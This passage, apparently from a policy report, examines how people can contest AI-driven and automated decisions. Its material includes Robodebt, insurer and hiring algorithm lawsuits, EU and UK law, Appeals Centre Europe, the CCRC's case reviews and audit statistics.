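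The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal these denials win more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and the other 998 patients would have to pay for their own care or go without it. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower than 90%. Patients who disagree with a denial may still not appeal it, since many are elderly and ill and may need the care before an appeal could finish.

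Faults in a learned model are also harder to prove than Robodebt's were. Sam could redo the department's sum by hand. A doctor might be able to show that one patient needed three more weeks in a nursing home, but even a good model will underestimate some patients' needs. To show that nH Predict does so systematically, lawyers would have to compare its predictions with what happened to thousands of patients, using records that the insurer holds. In September 2025, a federal judge refused UnitedHealth's request to limit how much it had to hand over. Pi and colleagues still listed the case as ongoing in 2026, almost three years after it began.

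A job applicant who complained to one employer would also not learn how the same screening software had treated her elsewhere. The software's provider might be the only organisation able to see the whole pattern. When applicants sued one provider, Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability, the company argued that it only supplied a tool and that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim about age discrimination.

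### Why a successful appeal changed so little

The tribunal member who hears Sam's appeal must decide whether he owes $5,200. Once she has seen his payslips, she can cancel the debt without asking how many other people received similar letters. A colleague might cancel another false debt the same afternoon, and neither would necessarily hear about the other's case. Deciding each case separately is sensible for most disputes, which usually depend on one person's circumstances, but it works badly when the error is in code that affects everyone.

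A low rate of appeals can also make a faulty system look accurate. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 false debts of $2,000 each, and only 200 people appeal, all successfully. The agency loses $400,000 and keeps $19.6 million. Its managers can report that appeals overturned only 2% of its decisions, although every appeal succeeded. A high success rate of appeals should therefore prompt an investigation, even though it cannot show how many of the other decisions are wrong.

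People who do appeal depend on evidence that the decision-maker controls. In Idaho, the state cut some disabled people's care budgets using a formula that it claimed was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues describe how the claimants' lawyers avoided having to prove what was wrong with the formula by arguing that the state had denied people a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They sued in 2012, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. But even a legal victory that covers everyone may achieve little if nobody enforces it. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt because it still had not replaced the formula.

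Most individual victories applied only to the people who won them. Judge Bondar's ruling and Carney's decisions bound the agencies only in those cases. An agency could obey each ruling and keep using its software, and a private company could keep using its own by settling with anyone who sued. In Arkansas, officials exempted some plaintiffs from an algorithm that had sharply cut home care, but resisted an audit or any wider change.

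The effect of a single appeal should arguably be limited, because tribunal members make mistakes and one mistaken decision should not shut down a lawful benefit system. The Australian department was entitled to think that Carney was wrong, but it could have tested its view by appealing and stopped sending out the debts in the meantime. Requiring an agency to either appeal against an adverse ruling or apply it to similar cases would protect the agency from mistaken rulings without letting it ignore correct ones. Someone would still have to notice which cases were similar.

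### How often does contesting an AI system work?

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems and coded the outcome of each. In their data, organisations withdrew the system in 16 cases and made technical repairs in five, and people received compensation in six. These categories overlap. Twenty of the disputes produced none of the three outcomes, though some of those led to changes in law or policy.

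The researchers found the 43 cases through news coverage, academic studies and a database of AI incidents, which they searched for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest". People who complained and gave up would rarely appear in these sources, so contests in general probably succeed less often than these did. The collection also includes disputes that have little to do with decisions about individuals, such as a hunger strike outside an AI company and a campaign against a data centre.

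The researchers' 15 cases on bias and resource allocation, which include UnitedHealth and Workday, are more relevant here. Organisations withdrew the system in eight of these cases, repaired it in three and paid compensation in three. Even these figures may overstate how often organisations put things right. The researchers count the Idaho case as a withdrawal despite the contempt ruling, and they count a dispute over McDonald's timekeeping software as compensated, although they report in their own summary that proceedings are continuing.

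Withdrawing a system does not undo the harm it has already caused. Only four of the 16 withdrawals also brought compensation or restored what people had lost. In some of the others, the organisation abandoned the system before using it, so there was nobody to compensate.

One of the fastest successes among the benefit, health and education cases suggests what the slower ones lacked. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places in England. Students protested, and within days the government went back to the grades their teachers had given. Pi and colleagues point out that the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and there was a ready alternative. It probably also helped that the students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. Robodebt's letters went out one at a time over several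 years, so each recipient could easily believe the mistake was their own.

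## What can people already demand when an AI system decides against them?

People in the EU, the UK and some US states already have legal rights when an AI-driven decision goes against them, and several public bodies hear complaints. An invented case illustrates what happens when someone tries to use these options.

Ines rents a room in a shared flat in an EU country and receives a housing allowance. In October 2026 a machine-learning model gives her a fraud score of 86 out of 100. An official opens her file, spends forty seconds on it and clicks "confirm". The agency stops the allowance and demands €3,000 back. In its letter, the agency cites "irregularities in your household declaration" but doesn't mention the model. Ines has done nothing wrong. Investigators used to mistake flatmates for undeclared couples, and the agency trained the model on their old cases, so thousands of people who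 share flats get high scores.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows them. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a benefit agency relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards, so a claimant's rights depend partly on where they live.

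The agency would probably say that Article 22 does not apply to her, because an official confirmed the result. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this defence in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had scored a woman whom a lender then turned down. It argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the lender would have had no explanation to give the woman, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to give her one.

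By the same reasoning, Ines could argue that the model decided her case and the official only approved the result. Her case differs because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and she would need to show how heavily the agency's officials relied on the score. The best evidence would be how often they reject it, a figure only the agency has.

If a decision counts as automated under EU law, the person affected can ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how her data had led to the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator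 or court decides how much she can see.

An explanation like that might tell Ines that she would have scored 30 if she lived alone. She could then move out, which is recourse. The explanation would also help her a little in contesting the decision, because it is odd for a shared flat to matter so much. But she still wouldn't know that the agency had trained the model on mistaken cases, or that thousands of other tenants had similar scores.

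Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions, and Liberties, another campaign group, warned that it could lead to more automated welfare decisions. The member states appeared to drop the change in their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The original Article 22 applies until those negotiations end.

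### The AI Act's rights start late

The EU's AI Act protects people better than the GDPR does when an official clicks to approve a system's output. *Article 86* (European Commission) gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a human was involved. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, which probably covers the model that scored Ines.

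It is less clear when she could use this right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. Ines could reply that Article 86, which the Omnibus did not change, refers directly to the list.

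Systems already in use have a longer grace period. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after December 2027, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, Ines could wait almost four years for her explanation. Someone refused a loan by a private lender that uses an old, unchanged system might never get an explanation under the Act, and would have to rely on the GDPR.

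The Article 26(11) duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps decide about them has also been postponed. This is a serious gap for Ines, because she has no reason to demand an explanation of a model she has never heard of.

Dana, the warehouse worker whose benefit stopped in months with two paydays, might get nothing from the Act even in 2030. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and software that only follows rules written by programmers probably doesn't qualify. Robodebt's income averaging probably wouldn't have qualified either. A review body that used this definition would have no power over some of the worst failures on record.

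Ines could also complain that the agency had broken the Act. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. A tenants' charity could do so without first finding a victim, which is useful when an error is systemic. But the authority need only take the complaint "into account" in its supervision. It doesn't have to rule on Ines's complaint, and the article gives it no power to restore her allowance.

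Someone who wants to complain under the EU's AI Act might not know where to write. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of a single point of contact by late July 2026, and three more countries were awaiting final national decisions. The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers, including daily penalties for operators that obstruct it, but it supervises only certain systems, such as those built into very large online platforms.

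Article 77 is for public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. The original version let them request documents about high-risk systems directly. Since the Omnibus, they have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The new version may widen what these bodies can get, because it covers "any information", not just documents. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to demand evidence directly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* sets the old and new wording side by side.

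If the documents don't settle the matter, the body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. This is the closest thing in the Act to the investigation Ines's case needs. But the tests are for finding breaches of fundamental rights law, and a model that is unfair to flatmates may not break that law, because discrimination law protects people on grounds such as ethnicity and disability, not living arrangements.

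### The UK and the United States

If Ines lived in Leeds, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would apply instead. The UK used to have the same Article 22 prohibition as the EU. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A claimant who had never heard of Article 22 might well benefit more from a letter telling her how to object than from the old prohibition.

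She would get that letter only if there had been "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, has said that a person always makes the final decision on claims its fraud model flags. This could be an excellent safeguard, or the official could spend forty seconds on the claim and accept the flag. The new law requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result, but the claimant cannot see how the official worked. She could complain to the data protection regulator, which would have to find out.

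In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare claimants have a constitutional right to a hearing before a state ends their benefits. The newer state laws on automated decisions mostly concern companies:

- **Minnesota:** since July 2025, people can question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it, and have the decision re-evaluated if the data was wrong.
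- **California:** from January 2027, businesses must give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing and jobs. They must also let people opt out, or in many cases offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.
- **Illinois:** since January 2026, employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions, and must not use it in ways that discriminate.
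- **Colorado:** a broad 2024 law promised reasons, correction of data and an appeal to a human. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it had taken effect, while they reconsidered its terms.

Minnesota's right to re-evaluation comes closest to a right to contest a decision, but it depends on finding incorrect data. Every fact in Ines's file is correct, so the right would not help her even if it covered public agencies. The Minnesota, California and Colorado laws also leave enforcement to state officials, so even someone with a strong case depends on an official to take it up. Illinois, by contrast, lets people bring their own discrimination claims.

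### Who would hear the complaint?

Ines could take her case to several bodies in Europe. Their exact powers differ by country, but the table shows the usual position.

| Body | What it could do for Ines | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit tribunal or court | Cancel the debt and restore the allowance | It normally decides only her case |
| Data protection authority | Order the agency to explain the score, or to stop using data unlawfully | It does not decide who is entitled to an allowance |
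| AI Act market surveillance authority | Investigate the model after her complaint | It owes her no ruling |
| Equality body | Obtain documents and request tests | It needs a possible breach of fundamental rights law |
| Ombudsman | Investigate how the agency treated her and recommend a remedy | The agency can usually refuse |

The tribunal is her best option. She could show it her tenancy agreement and probably win without mentioning the model, and the agency would have to pay. But as with the Robodebt appeals, winning would not help the other flatmates.

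A data protection authority can act against a whole system, since it can ban an unlawful use of data as well as fine the organisation responsible. The Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, but only in December 2021, after the cabinet had resigned. The fine moved money within the state, and the parents had to get their compensation elsewhere.

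Ombudsmen are free to use and can look at how an organisation behaved as well as whether it followed the law. But the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman cannot start an investigation without a complaint, and people can complain about a government department only through a Member of Parliament. The Ombudsman's recommendations are also not binding. In 2024 it recommended compensation for women whom the government had been slow to tell about changes to their pension age. The government accepted that it had delayed but refused to pay.

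Legislators chose these limits. The public service ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can start their own inquiries. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about banks and insurers, makes decisions that bind the company if the customer accepts them. Someone wronged by a British insurer's model could therefore have a stronger remedy than someone wronged by a government department's.

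Robodebt showed that a review body needs more than the power to start its own investigations. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme on its own initiative and reported in April 2017, more than two years before the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. The Ombudsman recommended better letters and fairer procedures but did not conclude that the debts were unlawful. The royal commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office, which had not received the 2014 legal advice against averaging. Even without that advice, an investigator who compared the method with the social security legislation might have concluded that the debts were unlawful.

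### Outside review of platform decisions

Europe already has one large experiment in outside review of decisions that organisations make very quickly, often by software. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users take disputes to independent bodies certified by national regulators. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives figures for the year to March 2026. Ines could not use this body, but its results are the best available guide to how such a body handles a large number of cases.

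It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. The CCRC completed 1,463 cases in the same year, but the newer body's cases are simpler. It decides only whether a platform followed its own policies, and usually has to look at a single post or video.

The centre also decided most cases without seeing the content. In 7,378 cases, or 72%, the platform did not supply the content within 30 days, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Counting the defaults as ordinary wins would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but that figure would reflect platforms' failure to send material more than their mistakes.

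The 59% comes from a selected set of cases, because people choose which decisions to dispute and platforms' responses affect which of those anyone can check. Almost half of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, and the centre sided with the user in 70% of them. It sided with the user in 48% of the other cases. That rate is still high enough to suggest that a second look is worthwhile for people who complain, but it does not mean that platforms get half their decisions wrong.

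The kind of dispute made an enormous difference to whether a review took place:

| Dispute | Share the centre could examine | Platform's decision overturned after review |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | About two-thirds of decisions | 63% |
| Content removed | About a third of decisions | 52% |
| Account suspended | Under 3% of eligible disputes | 35% |

Reviewers can follow a user's link to a post that is still online, but they usually need the platform's help if it has removed the post or suspended the account. Users with suspended accounts therefore got the least review, though they perhaps had the most to lose. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent the profile's short biography instead. The Sun Malaysia reports that YouTube responded to criticism in the centre's previous report by saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users'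 data. YouTube has since sent its first items for review.

Even a successful appeal may change nothing. Platforms must engage with Appeals Centre Europe in good faith, but its decisions do not bind them, and it still does not receive consistent data on whether they comply. Some platforms do comply. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about a picture Facebook had removed, and Meta restored it in March. But many users with suspended accounts get a default decision in their favour and still do not get their accounts back, and the centre hears from frustrated users every week.

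Platforms' internal appeals correct far more decisions than outside bodies do. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally under the Act, and that platforms reversed about 50 million of them (30%). All outside bodies together reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. An outside body therefore can't replace a decent internal appeal and is more useful for finding the errors that internal reviewers keep making. The centre has started to do this by publishing overturn rates for each policy.

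### Earlier proposals for a watchdog

Around the start of 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, researchers at the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, argued that the GDPR did not guarantee people an explanation of a particular automated decision. They called for a trusted third party that could audit algorithms and investigate for people who thought a decision was unfair. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling has since entitled people to more of an explanation than the three expected, but it did not create such a third party.

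In 2023, the Robodebt royal commission recommended that Australia consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical quality, fairness and usability. The government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, and in late 2024 it consulted on a legal framework for automated decisions. But it could follow the recommendation without creating or expanding a body, because it only has to consider doing so. An auditor might also discover the problem with Ines's model before anyone complained, but someone else would have to reopen her flatmates' cases and repay the flatmates.

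A 2022 paper from Berkeley proposed an ombudsman for AI. One advantage for Ines is that an ombudsman does the investigating, so she would not need a lawyer. But unless legislators gave the office binding powers, the agency could ignore its report and keep the money.

In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) focus on what the injured person has to do, which they divide into four steps: starting the process, finding the right place to complain, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. Ines has trouble with the first step because nobody has told her about the model. Pi and Proctor argue that governments have put most of their effort into preventing harm and too little into repairing it. They also criticise schemes that only collect reports of AI incidents, since a database doesn't help the people in it unless it leads to a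 remedy.

None of these proposals appears to have produced a permanent body that investigates AI-driven decisions after people have exhausted other routes and sends the faulty ones back for correction. Appeals Centre Europe comes close in some ways, but it covers only social media and usually cannot examine a decision without the platform's cooperation. It also accepts disputes only about decisions from the previous six months, which would exclude a systemic error that takes two years to emerge.

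### Are regulators and courts enough?

*Recital 170* of the EU's AI Act states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems harm. The UK government took a similar view in 2023, when it chose to rely on existing regulators and told them to apply principles that included contestability and redress.

There is a good case for relying on existing regulators, tribunals and courts. Financial regulators and benefit tribunals understand credit and benefits better than a general AI body would. A new institution would also give people like Ines one more place to apply to by mistake. Courts can sometimes stop an entire system. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Campaign groups were among those who brought the case, and they did not have to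 prove that the system had wrongly flagged any particular person.

*SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* also support the argument, because each began with one person's complaint and produced a rule for the whole EU. But the woman in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Austrian case, had already won before a national court in 2019. The company then gave her too little information, the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment declined to act, and she was still trying to get a proper explanation when the EU court ruled in February 2025. Few people would spend more than five years pursuing a case over a €10 phone contract, and most would never learn that they could bring one.

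Pi and Proctor note that when the UK government issued its first guidance to regulators in February 2024, it could cite far fewer standards and examples of good practice for contestability and redress than for its other principles. The government was still asking what routes people had to contest an AI system's output, and whether those routes were suitable. Existing regulators may still be able to provide contestability and redress, but this makes it hard to be confident that they were already doing so.

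Legislators could fix much of what goes wrong for Ines without creating a new body. They could bring forward the duty to tell people about the model, let tribunals order an agency to look for similar cases, and make ombudsmen's findings binding. These changes might well be cheaper than a review body and would help people sooner. They would do less for a flatmate who received the same letter in 2024, assumed the agency was right, and paid, because his deadline for appealing has passed and no tribunal is hearing his case.

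## How could a review body find systemic errors and choose among them?

The flatmate who paid in 2024 will never apply to a review body, because he thinks the agency was right. A body could help him by tracing every decision that a known fault had affected. If nobody knew about the fault, the body could check a random sample of the agency's decisions. The CCRC has always depended mainly on applications. It has recently begun to trace cases as well, but none of its special projects audits convictions at random.

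### How few people apply

Even a well-publicised fault produces few applications. The 61 Horizon cases that the CCRC had under review in 2020 were about one for every twelve people the Post Office had prosecuted. The alleged appeal rate for UnitedHealth's denials was far lower, at about 0.2%, though the two figures measure different things. Someone with a criminal record has much more reason to apply than someone who has lost a month's housing benefit, so a review body for AI-driven decisions should probably expect a rate closer to the lower figure.

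Some people cannot appeal in the usual way. In 2002 a magistrates' court convicted a 14-year-old girl, whom the CCRC calls Ms AB, of offences that included possessing an imitation firearm. A man she had met when she was 11 was sexually exploiting her, and the authorities had failed to protect her. Because she had pleaded guilty, she had no ordinary right to appeal against the convictions. She applied to the CCRC in January 2024, and it referred her case in May 2026.

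By then, a national audit had called for urgent action on failures to protect children like her. The CCRC's chair told other victims that "they only need to apply", though she accepted that applying would be distressing. Applying is also a lot to expect of people who may not know that what happened to them could undermine their convictions. The CCRC is working with the police and a public inquiry to make applying easier, but it still depends on victims coming forward.

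The great advantage of applications is that applicants sometimes know things no official has noticed. Winston Trew gives an example in the CCRC's *Police Misconduct*. In 2013 Stephen Simmons rang a radio programme about his conviction for stealing mailbags in the 1970s, and a barrister on the programme advised him to look up the arresting officer, Derek Ridgewell, online. Simmons discovered that Ridgewell had later been jailed for the same kind of theft, and found a book about him by Trew, whom Ridgewell had also framed. Simmons applied to the CCRC with this evidence, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in January 2018.

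### Tracing the Ridgewell cases

Ridgewell was a British Transport Police detective who framed innocent people in the 1970s, many of them young black men. He went to prison in 1980 and died there two years later. Nobody reviewed his old cases when he was jailed.

Simmons's successful appeal didn't lead to a prompt review of them either. Two other men, Christopher Poulter and Kevin Biggs, had been convicted with him, and neither had appealed, because lawyers had told them they had no grounds. According to the CCRC's *Fifteenth case involving corrupt police officer Derek Ridgewell* (2026), the case against Biggs rested on the same facts and evidence as the case against Simmons. Yet the CCRC received no application for Biggs until February 2026, eight years after Simmons cleared his name and 22 years after Biggs died. It then referred the case within about two months.

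The investigation was quick because the earlier appeals had already established what Ridgewell was like. Most of the eight-year delay occurred because nobody had applied. Anyone reading Simmons's file in 2018 would have seen the names of the other two men. According to the CCRC (2026), Poulter applied in November 2025 after the British Transport Police, who are now looking for Ridgewell's victims, contacted him.

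The CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, the courts had overturned the convictions in all 17 of its Ridgewell referrals. The latest two concerned Wayne Green and Andrew Sam, teenagers convicted of attempted theft in 1972. Foot's *Two cleared 55 years on…* (2026) reports that campaigners connected them with Ridgewell only by searching a newspaper archive, where they found a 200-word court report in the Marylebone Mercury. The campaigners believe that Ridgewell may have framed hundreds of people. A CCRC commissioner told The Justice Gap that tracing them is now very difficult because most of the original records have been destroyed.

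### Searching old files for DNA

The CCRC can trace cases more easily when it starts from its own files. Its Thematic Opportunities Group looks for problems that may affect several convictions, such as a discredited expert witness, and then oversees searches of closed cases, which the CCRC's *Special Projects* calls "trawls". The largest is the Forensic Opportunities Programme, which follows Henley's recommendation to look again for DNA evidence. The CCRC also searched for any record of a similar review after Victor Nealon's case and concluded that it had never done one.

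The programme covers people convicted of rape or murder before 2016 whose applications the CCRC had closed. The CCRC gives these figures up to March 2026:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Identified from the CCRC's records | 5,695 |
| Passed to detailed review because the offender's identity was in dispute | 2,553 |
| Reviewed so far | 728 |
| Led to further inquiries | 69 |
| Produced new forensic evidence | 3 |

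If a man admits killing someone but says it was self-defence, finding his DNA at the scene doesn't settle whether it was. The CCRC could sensibly exclude 55% of the cases at the first stage for reasons like this, without commissioning any tests.

Only three cases have produced new evidence so far, and some of the results support the original conviction. If the remaining 1,827 cases produce new evidence at the same rate, there will be seven or eight more, though a rate based on three cases could easily be wrong. The programme spent £550,000 on staff in 2025–26, or very roughly £750 for each case reviewed so far. That seems a reasonable price for a chance of finding another wrongful conviction like Andrew Malkinson's. The CCRC hopes to review 400 to 600 cases a year for the next four years. At the lower rate, it would still have more than 200 left after four years, and the work depends on continued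 funding.

Its main weakness is that it can find only people who have already applied. It could also repeat old mistakes if the staff choosing cases for testing misunderstand DNA, as they did in Malkinson's case. APPEAL's co-director complained to The Justice Gap that the CCRC had not mentioned any forensic scientists when it announced the detailed reviews. The CCRC has since recruited a forensic science adviser.

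Poor records can hide cases too. The CCRC found 5,467 cases in its first search, and the other 228 only after it improved the data on some of its earliest files. HMCPSI reported that some staff still track their work in their own spreadsheets instead of the central case system, which could make the next search harder.

The CCRC has also arranged for the National DNA Database to alert it if an unidentified profile from one of its cases is ever matched. An AI review body could similarly check every newly discovered software fault against its closed cases.

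### Sentences with a shared legal error

Between 2005 and 2012, courts could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP), a sentence with a minimum term but no fixed release date. Parliament then abolished it but left existing prisoners to serve it. In 2024 the Court of Appeal began quashing some of these sentences because the sentencing judges had paid too little attention to how young and immature the offenders were.

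The CCRC announced a project on the sentences in August 2025. It received almost 150 applications in seven months and is also reviewing applications it had closed. Drawing on its experience with the Post Office cases, it set up a specialist group and a standing committee to decide the applications. By late September 2026, it had referred 25 cases that year and had more than 250 under review, according to The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year*.

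At that point, 856 people with IPP sentences had never been released, and another 1,415 were back in prison on recall. The CCRC was reviewing about one case for every nine of these prisoners. It hasn't necessarily missed the rest, since the project concerns people sentenced as children or young adults.

The CCRC referred a few cases first, and the court's April 2026 ruling on them helped it assess the others. An AI review body could use test cases in the same way, but should often be able to work faster afterwards. Someone still has to read what the judge said about the teenager in each IPP case, whereas Dana's software made the same mistake every time.

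### From jailed officers to faulty software

In September 2026, APPEAL and researchers at the University of York proposed Trew's Law, named after Winston Trew, to prevent a repeat of the Ridgewell cases. It would require an automatic review of a serving or former police officer's cases whenever the officer receives an immediate prison sentence. *Trew's Law* (Akoo, 2026) reports that at least 64 officers went to prison between 2023 and 2026. The Justice Gap's *‘Trew’s Law’ urges automatic review of jailed cop’s files* (2026) puts the rate at about 21 a year. No central system records when an officer is jailed or whether anyone reviews the officer's cases.

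The police and prosecutors would have to list every finished case in which the officer played a material role, for example by giving evidence or handling disclosure. Someone independent would oversee decisions about which convictions were at risk, and the people affected would be told. The government would publish annual figures. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls the present system "discretionary, opaque, and unpredictable".

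The trigger is easy to apply because nobody can dispute that an officer has gone to prison. But it comes late, since Ridgewell framed people for years before he was jailed. It would also miss an officer who was sacked for lying but never prosecuted. And it would include some officers whose crimes had little to do with their police work, although a quick look at their cases might still be worthwhile.

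Under a similar rule for AI, a confirmed defect would trigger a review of every decision made by that version of the system. The deployer would have to list the decisions, and the review body would make sure someone checked them. The first person to prove that the software had miscounted four-weekly wages would then have helped everyone else on four-weekly pay.

Agreeing that a system had a defect would be harder than agreeing that an officer was in prison. The benefit agency might call the four-weekly problem a "known limitation" rather than a defect. The rule would need to state what counts as confirmation, such as a tribunal's finding, a regulator's report, the review body's own tests, or a provider's notice that it had fixed a fault. Making fix notices the only trigger would be risky, because providers could start describing their repairs as routine updates.

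A defect also doesn't make every decision wrong. The CCRC quotes prosecutors in one of the Ridgewell appeals as saying that misconduct by corrupt officers "does not mean that every case where there was a conviction is unsafe". The rule should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic reversal. Most reviews could be very short. A database search could find the claimants who had two paydays in one month and lost their benefit, and a computer could recalculate their wages. Nobody would need to open the files of people on monthly pay.

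The version number is only a starting point for finding the affected decisions. If programmers introduced the fault in version 3 and removed it in version 9, the review would have to cover versions 3 through 8. The provider might also have sold the same software to other agencies, which would need to check their own decisions.

A learned model such as the one that scored Ines is more difficult, because training on mistaken cases could have affected all its scores. The agency could remove those cases, retrain the model and compare the old scores with the new ones. People flagged only by the old model would be good candidates for early review. But a lower new score wouldn't prove that someone's debt was wrong, since the new model could also make mistakes.

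### What a random audit adds

Neither applications nor tracing can show how common errors are. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them, or 5,000, are wrong. If 1% of the people wronged apply to the review body, it will receive 50 valid applications. If 1% of the people whose decisions were correct also apply, it will receive another 950.

Even if the review body identified all 50 valid applications, it couldn't work out how many errors the agency had made. The agency might have made 5,000 errors and 1% of the victims applied, or it might have made 500 and 10% applied.

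A random audit avoids this problem because the people affected don't choose whether they are in it. If the body checks 300 of the 100,000 decisions, it should find about 15 errors, though by chance it could easily find eight or 22. With 15 errors, its estimate of the error rate is 15/300, or 5%. The usual 95% range around an estimate *p* from a sample of *n* decisions is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

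Here that gives 5% plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%, or between 2,500 and 7,500 mistakes. This estimate is not very precise, but it is enough to show that the 50 valid applications were a small part of the problem. Halving the margin of error would require a sample four times as large.

An audit can still miss an error that is concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people are on four-weekly pay, and the software has wrongly stopped payments to 500 of them. The other 4,500 errors are spread among the other 99,000 people. A random sample of 300 would include about three people on four-weekly pay, and probably one or two of the 500 errors. It would have a 22% chance of including none of those errors and a 56% chance of including no more than one. An auditor who saw a single case would have little reason to suspect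 that half the group had lost money.

The solution is to stratify the audit, which means dividing people into groups and taking a separate sample from each. The review body could still check 300 decisions but take 100 of them from people on four-weekly pay:

| | People | Wrong decisions | Simple sample: checked / errors expected | Stratified sample: checked / errors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
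| Four-weekly pay | 1,000 | 500 | 3 / 1 or 2 | 100 / 50 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 4,500 | 297 / 13 or 14 | 200 / 9 |

Nobody could overlook 50 errors in 100 decisions. To estimate the overall error rate, though, the auditor has to weight each group by its share of the population. Adding the two groups together gives 59 errors in 300 decisions, or almost 20%, which is far too high because the sample deliberately included so many people on four-weekly pay. They are 1% of the population and have an error rate of 50%, while the other 99% have a rate of about 4.5%, so weighting brings the overall rate back to 5%.

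Auditors must first think of the right groups, and the agency must have recorded who belongs to them. Auditors would probably divide people by age, sex, ethnicity and disability, since discrimination law covers these, but might never think to divide them by how often they are paid. Applications can reveal groups that auditors missed. If six of the 50 valid applications mention four-weekly pay, the next audit should sample people paid this way separately.

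An auditor must also be able to recognise an error. Dana's problem arose even though the computer followed its instructions, so to find it the auditor would have to decide each case again from the law and the original evidence. For some systems even that isn't possible. If a lender refuses someone a loan, nobody will ever find out whether they would have repaid it. The auditor could check that the lender had used the right income and followed its own rules, but couldn't count how many good borrowers it had turned away.

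### Which error should come first?

The CCRC takes cases mostly in order of arrival, but it has long given prisoners priority. In 2003 a minister told Parliament that prisoners generally got a year's priority over people at liberty, and that prisoners challenging their sentences usually came ahead of those challenging their convictions (Hansard (2003)). Prisoners still get faster decisions overall. In 2025–26 the CCRC closed 80.6% of their cases within a year of receiving them, compared with 70.4% for people at liberty. The CCRC seems to achieve this by starting prisoners' cases sooner, because its reviews of those cases took slightly longer than its reviews for people at liberty.

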